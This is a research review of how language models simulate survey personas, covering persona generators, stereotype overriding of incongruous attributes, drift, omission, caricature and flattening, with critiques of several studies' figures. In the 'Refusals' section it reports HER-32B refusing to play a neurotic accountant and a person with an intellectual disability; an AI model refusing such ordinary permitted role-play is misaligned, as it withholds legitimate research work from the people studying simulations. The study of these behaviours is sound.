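In *Persona Generators* (2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to restore the unusual people that model-written personas tend to leave out. They distinguish density matching, which makes each kind of person as common in the simulation as in reality, from support coverage, which includes every kind at least once, however rare. They argue that coverage matters more for stress tests because a rare user may be the one who exposes a serious failure. In their experiments, simply asking a model for diverse personas usually produced stereotypical ones and missed extreme or unusual combinations of traits.

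Their solution is a program that writes personas in two stages. The first decides where each person should stand on a few dimensions relevant to the test, such as dietary preferences and budget for a food-delivery app. The second expands each position into a full description. To improve the program, Paglieri and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best:

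1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires, each covering a different topic and usually two or three dimensions. Ten of these served only for the final test.
2. Each candidate program produced 25 personas per questionnaire, and the model Gemma 3 27B answered as them.
3. Six measures scored how widely the answers were spread, including the size of the largest empty region.
4. AlphaEvolve revised the most successful programs, for 500 rounds in all.

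Most of the best programs ended up choosing points by quasi-random sampling, which spreads them evenly over a space, and then having a language model describe a person at each point. The model therefore no longer determined how common each combination was.

The researchers also compared the answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 people on a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers had not used this questionnaire to develop the programs. Coverage is the share of the human range that the personas reached, and the last column gives the share of personas within that range.

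| Method | Coverage | Within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 98% |
| Program written by Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions to be diverse | 54.1% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 100% |
| Name only | 28.1% | 100% |

A separate group of real people reached 91.1%, so even the best program missed a large part of human variety, and the others missed more. The evolved program also matched the density of the human answers more closely than the other programs did, although Paglieri and colleagues did not optimise it for this.

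This is the most direct evidence that model-written populations lack unusual trait combinations, but it comes only from the personas' answers. Gemma 3 27B played all of the personas, and models tend to give similar answers even when playing different people. Nemotron-Personas, which takes its demographics from a statistical model, may have scored low because Gemma's answers did not reflect differences in the persona descriptions. The winning programs stated beliefs and typical behaviour explicitly, which would have given Gemma more detail to base its answers on.

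Paglieri and colleagues had three language models judge whether 1,000 of the program's personas were realistic. The judges rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of them realistic, and objected to personas such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund professional. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to the writing model's "strong pull toward the mean", which also makes unusual personas scarce. A judge with a similar tendency may mistake rare personas for implausible ones.

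A product test shows why high plausibility can be a bad sign. Simulated customers reacted to the default plan of an imaginary food-delivery app. The evolved program's personas revealed 77% of the problems found by all the methods together, including flatmates having little room in a shared fridge and older people wanting to order by landline. Personas with only a name revealed 16%, yet the judge, again a language model, gave their reactions the highest plausibility score, 4.96 out of 5.

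### Does DeepPersona add realism or only variety?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPERSONA*, try to prevent stereotypes by limiting what the model may choose. Their program writes personas with roughly 200 attributes each, which it selects from a list of 8,496 that a model extracted mainly from conversations with chatbots. It works in four steps:

1. It draws age, gender, occupation and location from fixed tables.
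2. A model infers the person's values from these, following a randomly chosen instruction to make them positive, negative or neutral. It then invents an attitude to life, some life events and a few interests.
3. The program ranks the remaining attributes by how close they are in meaning to the core ones and divides them into near, middle and far thirds. It selects from these at a ratio of 5:3:2.
4. The model fills in a value for each selected attribute, taking the profile so far into account.

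The ratio in the third step still favours attributes related to the core, though less strongly than a model left to itself might. Out of 200 attributes, it would take 100 from the near third, 60 from the middle and 40 from the far one, whereas an even draw would take about 67 from each. The ratio also determines only which subjects the profile covers. If a draw from the far third adds musical taste to an accountant's profile, the model still determines which music, and this can be whatever it associates with accountants.

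The random instruction in the second step affects the values themselves, and the prompt says that these values may conflict with the person's background. But if the program picks the label without regard to the person's age or job, it is again sampling independently, this time for outlook. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a similar compromise. One of its two methods for creating personas draws five personality scores independently, while the other has a model infer several plausible people from a passage of real text.

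As evidence of variety, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o rated their personas 4.12 out of 5 for uniqueness, compared with 2.86 for OpenCharacter, an earlier method. A high score means that GPT-4o rated a persona as uncommon, so an implausible persona, such as a five-year-old accountant, could also score highly.

The evidence on realism comes from surveys. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 people in each of six countries and compared their answers to six questions with real answers from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. One measure was the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. For the United States, the gap was 0.331 with DeepPersona, 0.365 with OpenCharacter, and 0.580 with only a prompt about the country's culture. DeepPersona had the smallest gap in all six countries, so its answers were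 the most realistic by this measure, though still far from the real ones.

A second comparison, on personality, is hard to interpret. DeepPersona's results for Argentina and India are identical to three decimal places on all four measures, and the culture prompt's results for the two countries also match each other to the same precision. These matches are unlikely to be coincidental and suggest an error in the table or the data.

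Both comparisons look at one question or trait at a time, so neither can show whether unusual combinations occur at the right rate. In the invented population of 100 people, a simulation could take all 40 supporters of higher military spending from the 70 people who are not liberal. It would then be missing every liberal who supports higher military spending, and, as with the child accountants, the totals would not reveal the error.

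*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) writes views that depart from the persona's party directly into the persona. One of its examples is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and whose views on taxes are noticeably more conservative than those of most people with similar politics. Personas who pay little attention to politics receive more of these departures. This prevents the model from deriving every opinion from the party label, but the population is realistic only if each departure is about as common as it is among real Democrats. Cross-tabulating party and opinion for both the personas and a real survey would show whether the rates match.

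## What does a model do when a persona's attributes clash?

When two of a persona's attributes make opposing replies more likely, the model's reply may reflect only one of them. For example, a model playing a liberal who wants more military spending may answer as a typical liberal would, with no sign that the prompt mentioned military spending. A simulated population can therefore misrepresent such people even when it includes the right share of them.

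A model silently repairs a persona when it drops, overrides or explains away a clashing attribute without saying so. Researchers have measured overriding in older and smaller models, and have counted which attributes models leave out when they introduce themselves. The evidence on refusals is only anecdotal, and there is hardly any on the stories models invent to reconcile clashing attributes.

### Six possible replies

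Take the 41-year-old accountant from the sample prompt, who is liberal and wants more military spending. Suppose a researcher asks whether she would vote for a candidate who promises to raise the defence budget. These replies are invented:

| Response | Sample reply | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Portray both attributes | "Yes. I'm liberal on most things, but I think we've let the military run down." | Both attributes appear |
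| Override one with the stereotype | "No. We spend far too much on weapons already, and schools need the money." | None in the reply, but it contradicts the profile |
| Omit one | "I'd have to see her whole budget. As an accountant, I want to know who's paying." | None, and it contradicts nothing |
| Invent a story that reconciles them | "Yes. My brother went to Iraq with worn-out equipment, and I haven't forgotten it." | A brother who is not in the profile |
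| Drift | "Yes, we need a stronger army." Ten questions later: "I'd cut defence before child care." | None in either reply, but they contradict each other |
| Refuse | "I can't play this person. A liberal wouldn't want a bigger military." | An open objection |

Only a refusal makes the problem obvious. Researchers can find an override by comparing the reply with the profile, and drift by comparing replies with one another, but neither comparison reveals an omission.

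The answer format also matters, because a rating from 1 to 5 would have left out the story about the brother. A 3 could then have meant an omission, a partial override or the accountant's considered view. The personality test that Xiao and colleagues gave their personas accepted only a single number.

Stories that reconcile clashing attributes are the hardest responses to judge, because real people also have reasons for their views. A liberal who wants a larger army may well have a brother who served. Xiao and colleagues include a self-introduction in which the model Qwen3-30B-A3B plays a 63-year-old electrician who was once arrested, and describes him as "a man who made a wrong turn and found his way back". The profiles had a field for a criminal record, but the model probably added the redemption itself. This addition makes the man more believable and also more conventional as a character.

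A story that changes what an attribute means is plainly a repair. If a model portrays a five-year-old accountant as a girl who keeps the books for her teddy bears' shop, it keeps both words from the profile but drops the occupation. If it has her explain depreciation fluently, it drops her age. No portrayal of her can be faithful to both attributes. Incongruous personas make better test cases because real people do combine the two attributes, so a model could in principle portray both. Chu and colleagues give the example of a conservative persona, "a traditionalist at heart", who believes that men and women have different roles but also that women should have equal opportunities to succeed.

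### How often the stereotype wins

The most direct measurement of overriding is the 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of liberals with conservatives supplied the definition of incongruity. The models are now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and four versions of Tulu 2, which other developers had built from Llama 2. Each persona had just two parts, a group and an opinion. The experiment ran as follows:

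1. For each of their three pairs of groups, Liu and colleagues took the 20 opinions that divided the two most.
2. They wrote five prompts for each of the 60 opinions. One gave the opinion alone. The other four added one group or the other, placed either before or after the opinion.
3. Each model wrote 50 statements per prompt that the person would agree with and other people would not. With seven models, this produced 60 × 5 × 50 × 7 = 105,000 statements.
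4. GPT-4 read each statement alongside the assigned opinion and its opposite, and chose which of the two it was more likely to support.

Steerability is the share of statements that GPT-4 matched to the assigned opinion. To check GPT-4's judgement, crowdworkers labelled 1,200 of the statements. The two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score of 96.3%, where both missed and false matches lower the score. Many disagreements were over statements that had little to do with the opinion or mentioned both sides.

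Averaged over the seven models, steerability was:

| Groups | Opinion alone | With the group that holds it more often | With the group that holds it less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Black and white people | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Men and women | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The last two columns differ by 16.6, 7.9 and 4.7 percentage points. The average is the 9.7% that Liu and colleagues report as their main result.

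Adding a matching group to an opinion made almost no difference, while adding a clashing one made the models much less reliable. For politics, the share of statements on the wrong side rose from 7.5% to 24.1%. The same opinions appear in every column, so the drop in reliability cannot be due to some opinions being harder to express than others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise. For example, because most liberals oppose higher military spending, the word "liberal" may make a model more likely to write a statement opposing it, even when the prompt says the persona supports it.

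The political gap was 26 points for the smaller Tulu 2 model, which was trained only on example answers, and 9 points for the larger one, which was also trained on people's preferences. But a larger model did not reliably have a smaller gap, since the gap was about 15 points for both sizes of Llama 2-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed every political opinion perfectly when the opinion was given alone, but its score fell to 83.5% when the opinion clashed with the persona's group. Its scores for race and gender hardly changed. This suggests that a model can follow instructions very well and still override a persona when the stereotype is strong enough.

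*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), a study of how steadily models maintain a persona, reports that models were often more consistent on characteristics that fitted the persona's stereotype. When the persona neither specified nor suggested a characteristic, the models often reverted to their own default personality.

Preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, helped most with opinions associated with liberals and women. Among the Llama-based models, steerability averaged 81.1% for those trained only on example answers and 90.3% for those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two kinds of model also had different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

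A model's own survey answers barely predict which personas it will override. Liu and colleagues asked each model the original Pew questions without a persona. The side it chose matched the side it was easier to steer towards only 51.5% of the time.

The scoring limits what the experiment can show about silent repair, because the 24.1% does not measure overriding alone. GPT-4 had to pick a side, so a vague statement could count as a failure even if it did not express the stereotype. A model that wrote only irrelevant remarks might score around 50%.

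The score also measures only whether the persona expresses the opinion, not whether it sounds like a member of its group. A model playing our accountant would get full marks for arguing for a larger army in the voice of a lifelong conservative, even if nothing it said sounded liberal. Liu and colleagues' other measurements suggest that models did not usually ignore the group. After they removed phrases such as "as a politically conservative individual", a classifier could still tell statements by clashing personas from statements written for the opinion alone about 66% of the time. This shows that the group changed the wording, but not that the speaker still sounded liberal.

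### Smaller models from later years

Chu and colleagues report newer results in their 2026 paper on QuirkyMind, a method for keeping a model faithful to unusual personas. They tested three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 3 8B. Each persona was a backstory based on the record of a real Pew respondent, such as a liberal with an income above $100,000. The model had to predict how that respondent had answered multiple-choice questions.

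They split the results according to whether the respondent's answer was the usual one for their group. About 61% of the answers in the full dataset were not, since any departure from the most common answer counts. QuirkyMind trains small additional components and also shows the model some of the person's earlier answers. Accuracy with and without it was:

| Model | Backstory only, usual answers | Backstory only, unusual answers | QuirkyMind, usual answers | QuirkyMind, unusual answers |
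|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% | 27.8% | 39.8% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5% | 26.8% | 40.6% | 38.2% |

With the backstory alone, the gap between usual and unusual answers is less than two points. This is weak evidence that the problem has almost gone away since 2024, because the models do little better than guessing and so have little room to do worse on unusual people. The questions that Chu and colleagues print have four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. With QuirkyMind, the models predict somewhat better, and the gap widens for all three.

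The results for politics, where Liu and colleagues found the strongest overriding, look unreliable. With the backstory alone, all three models scored exactly 13.8%, with identical scores on the usual answers (17.9%) and the unusual ones (12.3%). Three different models would not get identical scores if they were responding to the personas.

One explanation is that the models picked the same option for everybody. The results with one earlier answer in the prompt support this. Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5% on politics, with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is exactly what two runs scoring 13.8% and 47.2% would give. Mistral also scored 47.2% with QuirkyMind. Perhaps one option was right for 13.8% of respondents and another for 47.2%. In that case, the large improvement in politics came from switching between those options and had nothing to do with unusual people.

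Llama's politics score with QuirkyMind is also inconsistent. It is 48.4% overall, but 17.9% for usual answers and 12.3% for unusual ones, and an average cannot be higher than both of its parts. Chu and colleagues present the rise from 13.8% to 48.4% as confirmation that their method overcomes stereotypes. Until someone explains these figures, the rise is weak evidence for that claim.

### Drift over a conversation

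Chu and colleagues also sorted about 400 errors from their experiments by type. They classed 36% as drift, in which the persona fades as the conversation grows and the replies become generic again. In another 12.5%, the model replaced conflicting views with a single consistent outlook, for example by making a social liberal who supports military spending liberal on everything. Because these percentages are shares of the errors rather than of all replies, and come from a system still under development, they don't measure how often either failure occurs.

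A model can drift from a persona even when the attributes don't clash, because the text of a long conversation can come to outweigh the persona description. An incongruous attribute may be more vulnerable to drift, because nothing else in the persona reinforces it. If the model stops portraying the accountant as liberal, her age and other opinions may bring it back to that, but they will not bring it back to her view on defence. No study seems to have tested this.

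The limited evidence on ordinary drift suggests that it can be slow. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to create training conversations for assistants. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how specific the users' messages were to their personas. With a basic simulator, the rating fell from 3.31 at the start to 3.20 at turn 20. When the model also kept a running record of the user's goals, mood and beliefs, the rating rose from 3.26 to 3.35. The full simulator also guided how the users conversed, and its advantage over the basic one was largest for the users' goals and close to zero for their identity. A running record might therefore do little to preserve an attribute such as age or political leaning.

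### What models leave out of a self-introduction

Xiao and colleagues asked eight models to introduce themselves as each of 1,144 personas, three times per persona. The prompt asked for several paragraphs on the person's background, values and view of the world. A program then searched the texts for keywords matching five of the 26 attributes:

| Attribute | Average share of introductions | Lowest model | Highest model |
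|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89% | 68% | 98% |
| Country | 86% | 55% | 95% |
| Politics | 57% | 18% | 73% |
| Age | 30% | 16% | 43% |
| Social class | 23% | 8% | 42% |

Xiao and colleagues caution that these figures measure what a model states, which may differ from what it uses. A persona who mentions a neighbourhood or a job can convey social class without naming it. Conversely, politics appears in more than half of the introductions, but political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the same personas' judgements of moral dilemmas.

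The keyword search makes errors of its own. Xiao and colleagues point out that "school" counts as a sign of age and "modest" as a sign of class, so the true rates for those attributes may be even lower. The rate for gender may also be too high. The keywords include "he" for men and "her" for women, each followed by a space, and these strings also occur at the ends of "the" and "other". Unless the program checked for whole words, almost any English text would count as stating the persona's gender.

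It is also unclear how much omission is too much. Xiao and colleagues had no human introductions for comparison, and few people would mention their social class to a stranger. They also didn't compare personas whose attributes clash with those whose attributes fit. If the model leaves politics out of our accountant's introduction, it may have avoided an awkward combination, or it may have made an omission that these models make 43% of the time anyway. Only an omission rate above normal would be evidence of silent repair.

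### Refusals

HER-32B refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant. Xiao and colleagues call this refusal a qualitative form of stereotyping, because it rests on an assumption about who can be an accountant. Their statistics on moral dilemma ratings had shown no sign of that assumption.

HER-32B also sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against dehumanising or stereotyping vulnerable groups. Here the model treated a single attribute as too sensitive to portray, rather than objecting to a clash between attributes. Xiao and colleagues give these refusals as examples and do not report how common they were.

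Refusals are easy to spot, but a program that discards unusable replies can hide them. Suppose that 10 of 100 personas have a disability and the model refuses to play four of them. The program keeps 96 replies, and the share from personas with a disability falls from 10% to 6.3%. Recording refusals separately for each attribute would reveal this drop.

### Filling the gaps in an unusual profile

Even a model that keeps every stated attribute has to invent the rest of the person. Sun and colleagues, who found that assistants often make unsupported claims about their users, also obtained a result that suggests models don't compensate for an unusual trait by making everything else stereotypical.

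They divided 150 user profiles into three groups of 50. Stereotypical users matched common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Counter-stereotypical users defied them. One was Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. Neutral users did neither. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which claims in the 12 models' texts went beyond the three facts given about each user:

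| User | Stereotyped claims | Claims with no basis | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about counter-stereotypical users than about stereotypical ones, with differences of 4 to 10.5 percentage points. The models included recent large ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

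This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who tested whether models kept a stated opinion, while Sun and colleagues looked at what models added to stated facts. A model could be prone to overriding an unusual fact, yet add fewer other stereotypes when it keeps that fact. For example, once a model has mentioned Derek's deadlift, it is hard to go on describing him as a typical kindergarten teacher.

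Alternatively, the unusual users may have given the models more usable details. A 500-pound deadlift is specific enough to fill a sentence in a dating profile, so the model has less to invent. The three groups contained different people with different facts, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. A better comparison would change one fact at a time, for example by making Derek a construction worker while keeping his knitting and weightlifting.

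The models in this study were also assistants writing about a user, and none had to speak as Derek. It is an open question whether a model playing him would stick as closely to the stated facts.

A smaller part of the same study shows that a model can keep an early assumption despite later evidence against it. For each of two users, every model kept a list of its inferences over eight rounds of conversation. In the second round, GPT-5.5 noted that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but GPT-5.5 kept the note. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model removed an inference because the user had contradicted it, although the instructions allowed this. Two users are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result is a reason to investigate further.

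### Can a model detect the clash and still say nothing?

Research on conflicting instructions suggests that a model may recognise a conflict without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas with no rule for which should take priority. The models acknowledged the conflict when asked directly, but often did not mention it while carrying out a task, when they frequently favoured one persona. Even replies that looked like compromises could favour one side.

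*ConInstruct* (2025) found much the same with ordinary instructions that contradict each other. Models, especially commercial ones, were good at detecting the contradictions when asked to. But in most of 3,600 replies from six models, the models did not openly acknowledge the contradictions.

So asking a model a question such as "Do these attributes conflict?" before a persona study is a poor way to predict what it will do later. The model may describe the conflict accurately and then override an attribute without saying so.

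The comparison is limited because two opposing personas are separate roles that a model has to choose between or blend, whereas a liberal who wants a larger army is one person with nothing to resolve. She would not normally preface her opinions by saying how unusual they are, so a model playing her should not either. Both attributes should still affect what she says.

### The missing evidence on frontier models

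As of December 2026, no published study appears to examine how the most capable models play personas whose attributes clash. Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-4 because they used it as the judge. Xiao and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and Chu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

The closest evidence concerns personas whose political identity conflicts with new information. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave Republican and Democratic personas briefing material and compared their reactions with those of real people. Some questions asked about statements criticizing a party, such as "Democrats just don't know enough". When the statement was about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's personas shifted by 0.24 in the opposite direction from people. When it was about their own party, they shifted in the same direction as people but further. A Gemini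 model's personas came close to the human result for the opposing party but shifted in the opposite direction from people for their own.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* attributes both patterns to stereotypes that override the briefing, namely hostility to the other side in GPT-5.1 and loyalty to one's own side in Gemini. This may be right, but an explanation that allows a different stereotype for each model would fit almost any pair of results. It would be more convincing if it had predicted which model would fail on which questions.

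A safety researcher therefore cannot assume that a current model overrides one political opinion in four, or that the problem has disappeared. Better instruction-following should help, as it apparently did for GPT-3.5 Turbo on race and gender, but that model still lost more than 16 points on politics.

### A test for silent repair

Existing studies supply most of the parts for a better test. It would start with matched personas that differ in one attribute at a time. For our accountant, there might be four versions with the same age, sex and job. The percentages below are invented:

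| Version | Supports more military spending | Answers other political questions as a liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal, wants more military spending | 70% | 60% |
| Conservative, wants more military spending | 95% | 5% |
| No political leaning given, wants more military spending | 93% | 35% |
| Liberal, no view on defence given | 15% | 90% |

Support for military spending falls from 93% to 70% when the persona becomes liberal, so the model sometimes overrides the persona's opinion. In the other column, liberal answers fall from 90% to 60% when the persona wants more military spending, so the model sometimes overrides the political leaning too. Liu and colleagues' experiment could have detected only the first fall. The second would need careful interpretation, because real liberals who want more military spending may also be less liberal on other subjects. Survey data could show how large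 a fall to expect.

Researchers should include indirect questions about the persona. A model asked for its political leaning can copy the word "liberal" from the prompt, but to choose between two tax plans it has to apply that attribute. Questions about the persona can also distort the rest of the conversation, because each one prompts the model to keep up an attribute it might otherwise have dropped. Researchers can avoid this by copying the conversation at several points, asking the questions in the copies, and continuing the original without them.

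A second model would then check every turn for contradictions. Wang and colleagues already use a version of this on their training conversations. Their judge reads the profile and the dialogue, then reports whether the simulated user has contradicted a fact such as age or occupation, and in which turn. It would catch a 39-year-old who claims to be 22, but not our accountant opposing the defence budget, because its instructions exclude opinions, preferences and emotions.

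Adding opinions to the check is difficult because people can change their minds during a conversation, which is what researchers hope to measure in a persuasion test. The check would need a control conversation about an unrelated topic, such as gardening. If the accountant turns against military spending during that conversation, an argument can't have caused the change.

The judge would also need checking. Wang and colleagues had people review 1,240 conversations that had passed all their automatic checks, and 98% met the reviewers' standard. In most of the failures, a generic scenario had displaced the persona. The review did not cover conversations that the checks had rejected, so it doesn't show how many of those were good. If a check mistook unusual people for inconsistent ones, it would reject good conversations, and this review would miss the error.

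The prompt for Wang and colleagues' basic simulator also includes a simple countermeasure, an instruction to note internal contradictions and choose a path "without resolving them artificially". Their experiments varied other parts of the simulator, so the effect of this instruction is unknown. Running the matched personas with and without it would give an estimate of that effect.

The number of replies needed depends on the size of the effect. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a researcher would need about 70 independent replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the political gap in Liu and colleagues' data, a drop from 92.5% to 75.9%. Detecting the gender gap, a drop from 82.8% to 78.1%, would take about 1,100 per version. Repeated replies from one persona tend to resemble each other, so it is better to vary the accountant's age, job and home town than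 to ask the same accountant repeatedly.

Invented stories should be counted separately because they don't contradict the profile. A researcher could list every new fact that either version of the persona mentions and compare how often each fact appears in the two versions. If the liberal accountant has a relative in the army in 40% of conversations and the conservative one does in 10%, the model is probably inventing relatives to explain the liberal accountant's views.

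## How do caricature and flattening affect simulated people?

Suppose a persona is a liberal who wants a larger army. If the model plays her as an ordinary liberal, comparing her replies with her profile can reveal the error. Other distortions can be found only by comparing personas with real people. For example, a model may make all its liberals too liberal, or too similar to one another, without any reply contradicting a profile. Researchers have measured these distortions mostly in personas with one or two group labels, so their effect on unusual combinations is largely inferred.

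### Four kinds of distortion

Caricature exaggerates the traits that set a group apart. Misportrayal shows a group as outsiders imagine it, not as its members describe themselves. Flattening loses the differences between members of one group. Persona collapse makes many different personas, from any group, cluster into a few patterns of response. Each could turn the 41-year-old liberal accountant who wants more military spending into someone more ordinary:

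| Distortion | What the accountant does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature | Denounces the arms trade when asked about her job | How real liberals talk about their jobs |
| Misportrayal | Shows the contempt for soldiers that some conservatives attribute to liberals | Liberals' own accounts of their views |
| Flattening | Gives the same answer on defence as every other simulated liberal | The spread of answers among real liberals |
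| Persona collapse | Rates the defence budget 3 out of 5, as does a conservative electrician | The spread of answers in the whole population |

Caricature can also have the opposite effect and make the persona even rarer. If the model exaggerates her view on defence instead of her liberalism, she talks only about defence.

On a yes-or-no question, caricature and flattening tend to occur together. In the invented population of 100 people, 20% of liberals and 49% of everyone else want more military spending. If a model lowers the share of liberals who want more spending to 5%, the gap between the groups grows from 29 to 44 points, and the liberals agree with one another more.

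### How CoMPosT detects caricature

Free text has no answer key, which makes exaggeration hard to measure. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, solve this by comparing a simulation with two simpler ones. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic. To test how GPT-4 portrays a nonbinary person commenting on computers in an online forum, they use three prompts:

- The target prompt names both the persona and the topic.
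- The default-persona prompt keeps the topic but replaces "nonbinary person" with "person".
- The default-topic prompt keeps the nonbinary person but names no topic.

The method then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 texts for each prompt, and a second model converts them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A classifier learns to tell the target texts from the default-persona texts, using 80% of them, and is tested on the rest. Its accuracy is the individuation score, and 50% means that it is guessing.
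3. A program finds the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic texts than in the default-persona texts, and the reverse. One set of words is typical of the persona and the other of the topic.
4. The program averages the embeddings for each set and subtracts the topic average from the persona average. The result is an axis that points from the topic towards the persona.
5. The program measures how closely each group of texts aligns with this axis, using cosine similarity, and rescales the target's result:

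exaggeration = (target − default persona) / (default topic − default persona).

Suppose the similarities are −0.1 for the default persona, 0.3 for the default topic and 0.2 for the target. The score is (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so the comments on computers are three-quarters of the way to being texts about nonbinary identity.

Individuation alone would be too strict a test because some groups really do differ. For example, a liberal's comment on abortion should be distinguishable from an unspecified person's. Measuring only exaggeration could mislead when a persona makes little difference to the text. If both defaults are nearly the same, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and random variation could produce a high score. The classifier guards against this by first checking that the persona changed the text at all.

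The classifier ruled out very little in practice, because its average accuracy was above 50% for all the personas, and above 95% when GPT-4 answered interview questions instead of writing forum comments. Identifying caricature therefore depended mostly on the exaggeration score. In the forum setting, this score was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for general topics such as health than for specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, because a general topic gives the model little to write about except the persona.

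The score measures how far the persona displaces the topic, so a portrayal can contain stereotypes and still score low. For example, GPT-4's "woman" scored low, although she praised her new vacuum cleaner when the prompt gave no topic.

Cheng and colleagues gave each persona a single label, so none was incongruous. Their method would need a change for the accountant, because her default-topic texts would reflect her whole profile, including her view on defence. To test whether "liberal" dominated the simulation, a researcher could instead build the persona end of the axis from texts by a simulated liberal with no stated view on defence.

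### Do models portray groups as outsiders see them?

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that misportrayal and flattening both result from how models learn. Online text rarely states its author's identity, and when a text mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted. A model therefore learns what to write after the words "blind person" partly from people who aren't blind.

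Wang and colleagues tested whether models answering as members of a group give answers closer to those of actual members or to outsiders' imitations. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, answered as members of each group.

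With four models and six measures of similarity, each question gave 24 comparisons per identity. The table shows how often the model was significantly closer to the outsiders for three of the identities:

| Persona | "What is it like to be…" (one question) | Political questions (two) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

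The six measures use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 independent experiments would be. The effect was also absent when the models judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote text more positively. But some of the answers clearly show an outsider's view. When asked about immigration, a persona with impaired vision said that they might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

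The high figure for white personas fits the argument about training data. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that describes someone as white may come from others. Names offer another test because they often appear beside text that the named person wrote. For Black men and women, replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually moved the answers closer to those of group members, but less so for white people.

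The evidence for flattening is more consistent. By nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people from the same group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five answer categories in 100 responses. Many of the models' non-binary personas complained that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one real participant used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, yet its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

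Post-training is a more likely cause of flattening than training with cross-entropy, which is Wang and colleagues' explanation. Jang and colleagues measured a loss of variety at each stage of post-training. Wang and colleagues say cross-entropy rewards models for producing likely text, but it is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so it does not reward a model for dropping minority views. Wizard Vicuna's answers were also flat, even though its training data left out moralising replies, so safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

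### Too much variation between profiles and too little within them

Newer models show caricature and flattening together. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the attributes of one respondent to the European Social Survey. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions that the same respondents had answered. For both people and models, they calculated how much of the variation in answers the attributes could predict.

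The table expresses everything as a share of the variation among real people. The last two columns follow approximately from the percentages they report:

| | Predictable from the profile | Not predictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

People with different profiles differ far more in Gemini's simulation than in reality, and people with the same profile differ far less. These errors nearly cancel out, so a researcher who checked only the overall spread of Gemini's answers would find little wrong. Repeating the simulation does not restore the missing differences, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the unpredictable part of the human variation.

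Suchecki and Florès also say that the models "barely track" the individuals, because the models' answers correlated with those of the matched people at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. This is too harsh, because if a profile predicts 19% of the variation in people's answers, even the best possible prediction from it would correlate with them at only about 0.44. The models' correlations are roughly 60% of that maximum.

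The attribute closest in meaning to a question tended to influence the answer most. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions. This suggests that, in a current model, the accountant's stated view might dominate her answer on the defence budget, while "liberal" might dominate her answers on taxes or immigration. She would then want a larger army but hold typical liberal views on everything else. Nobody has tested this directly.

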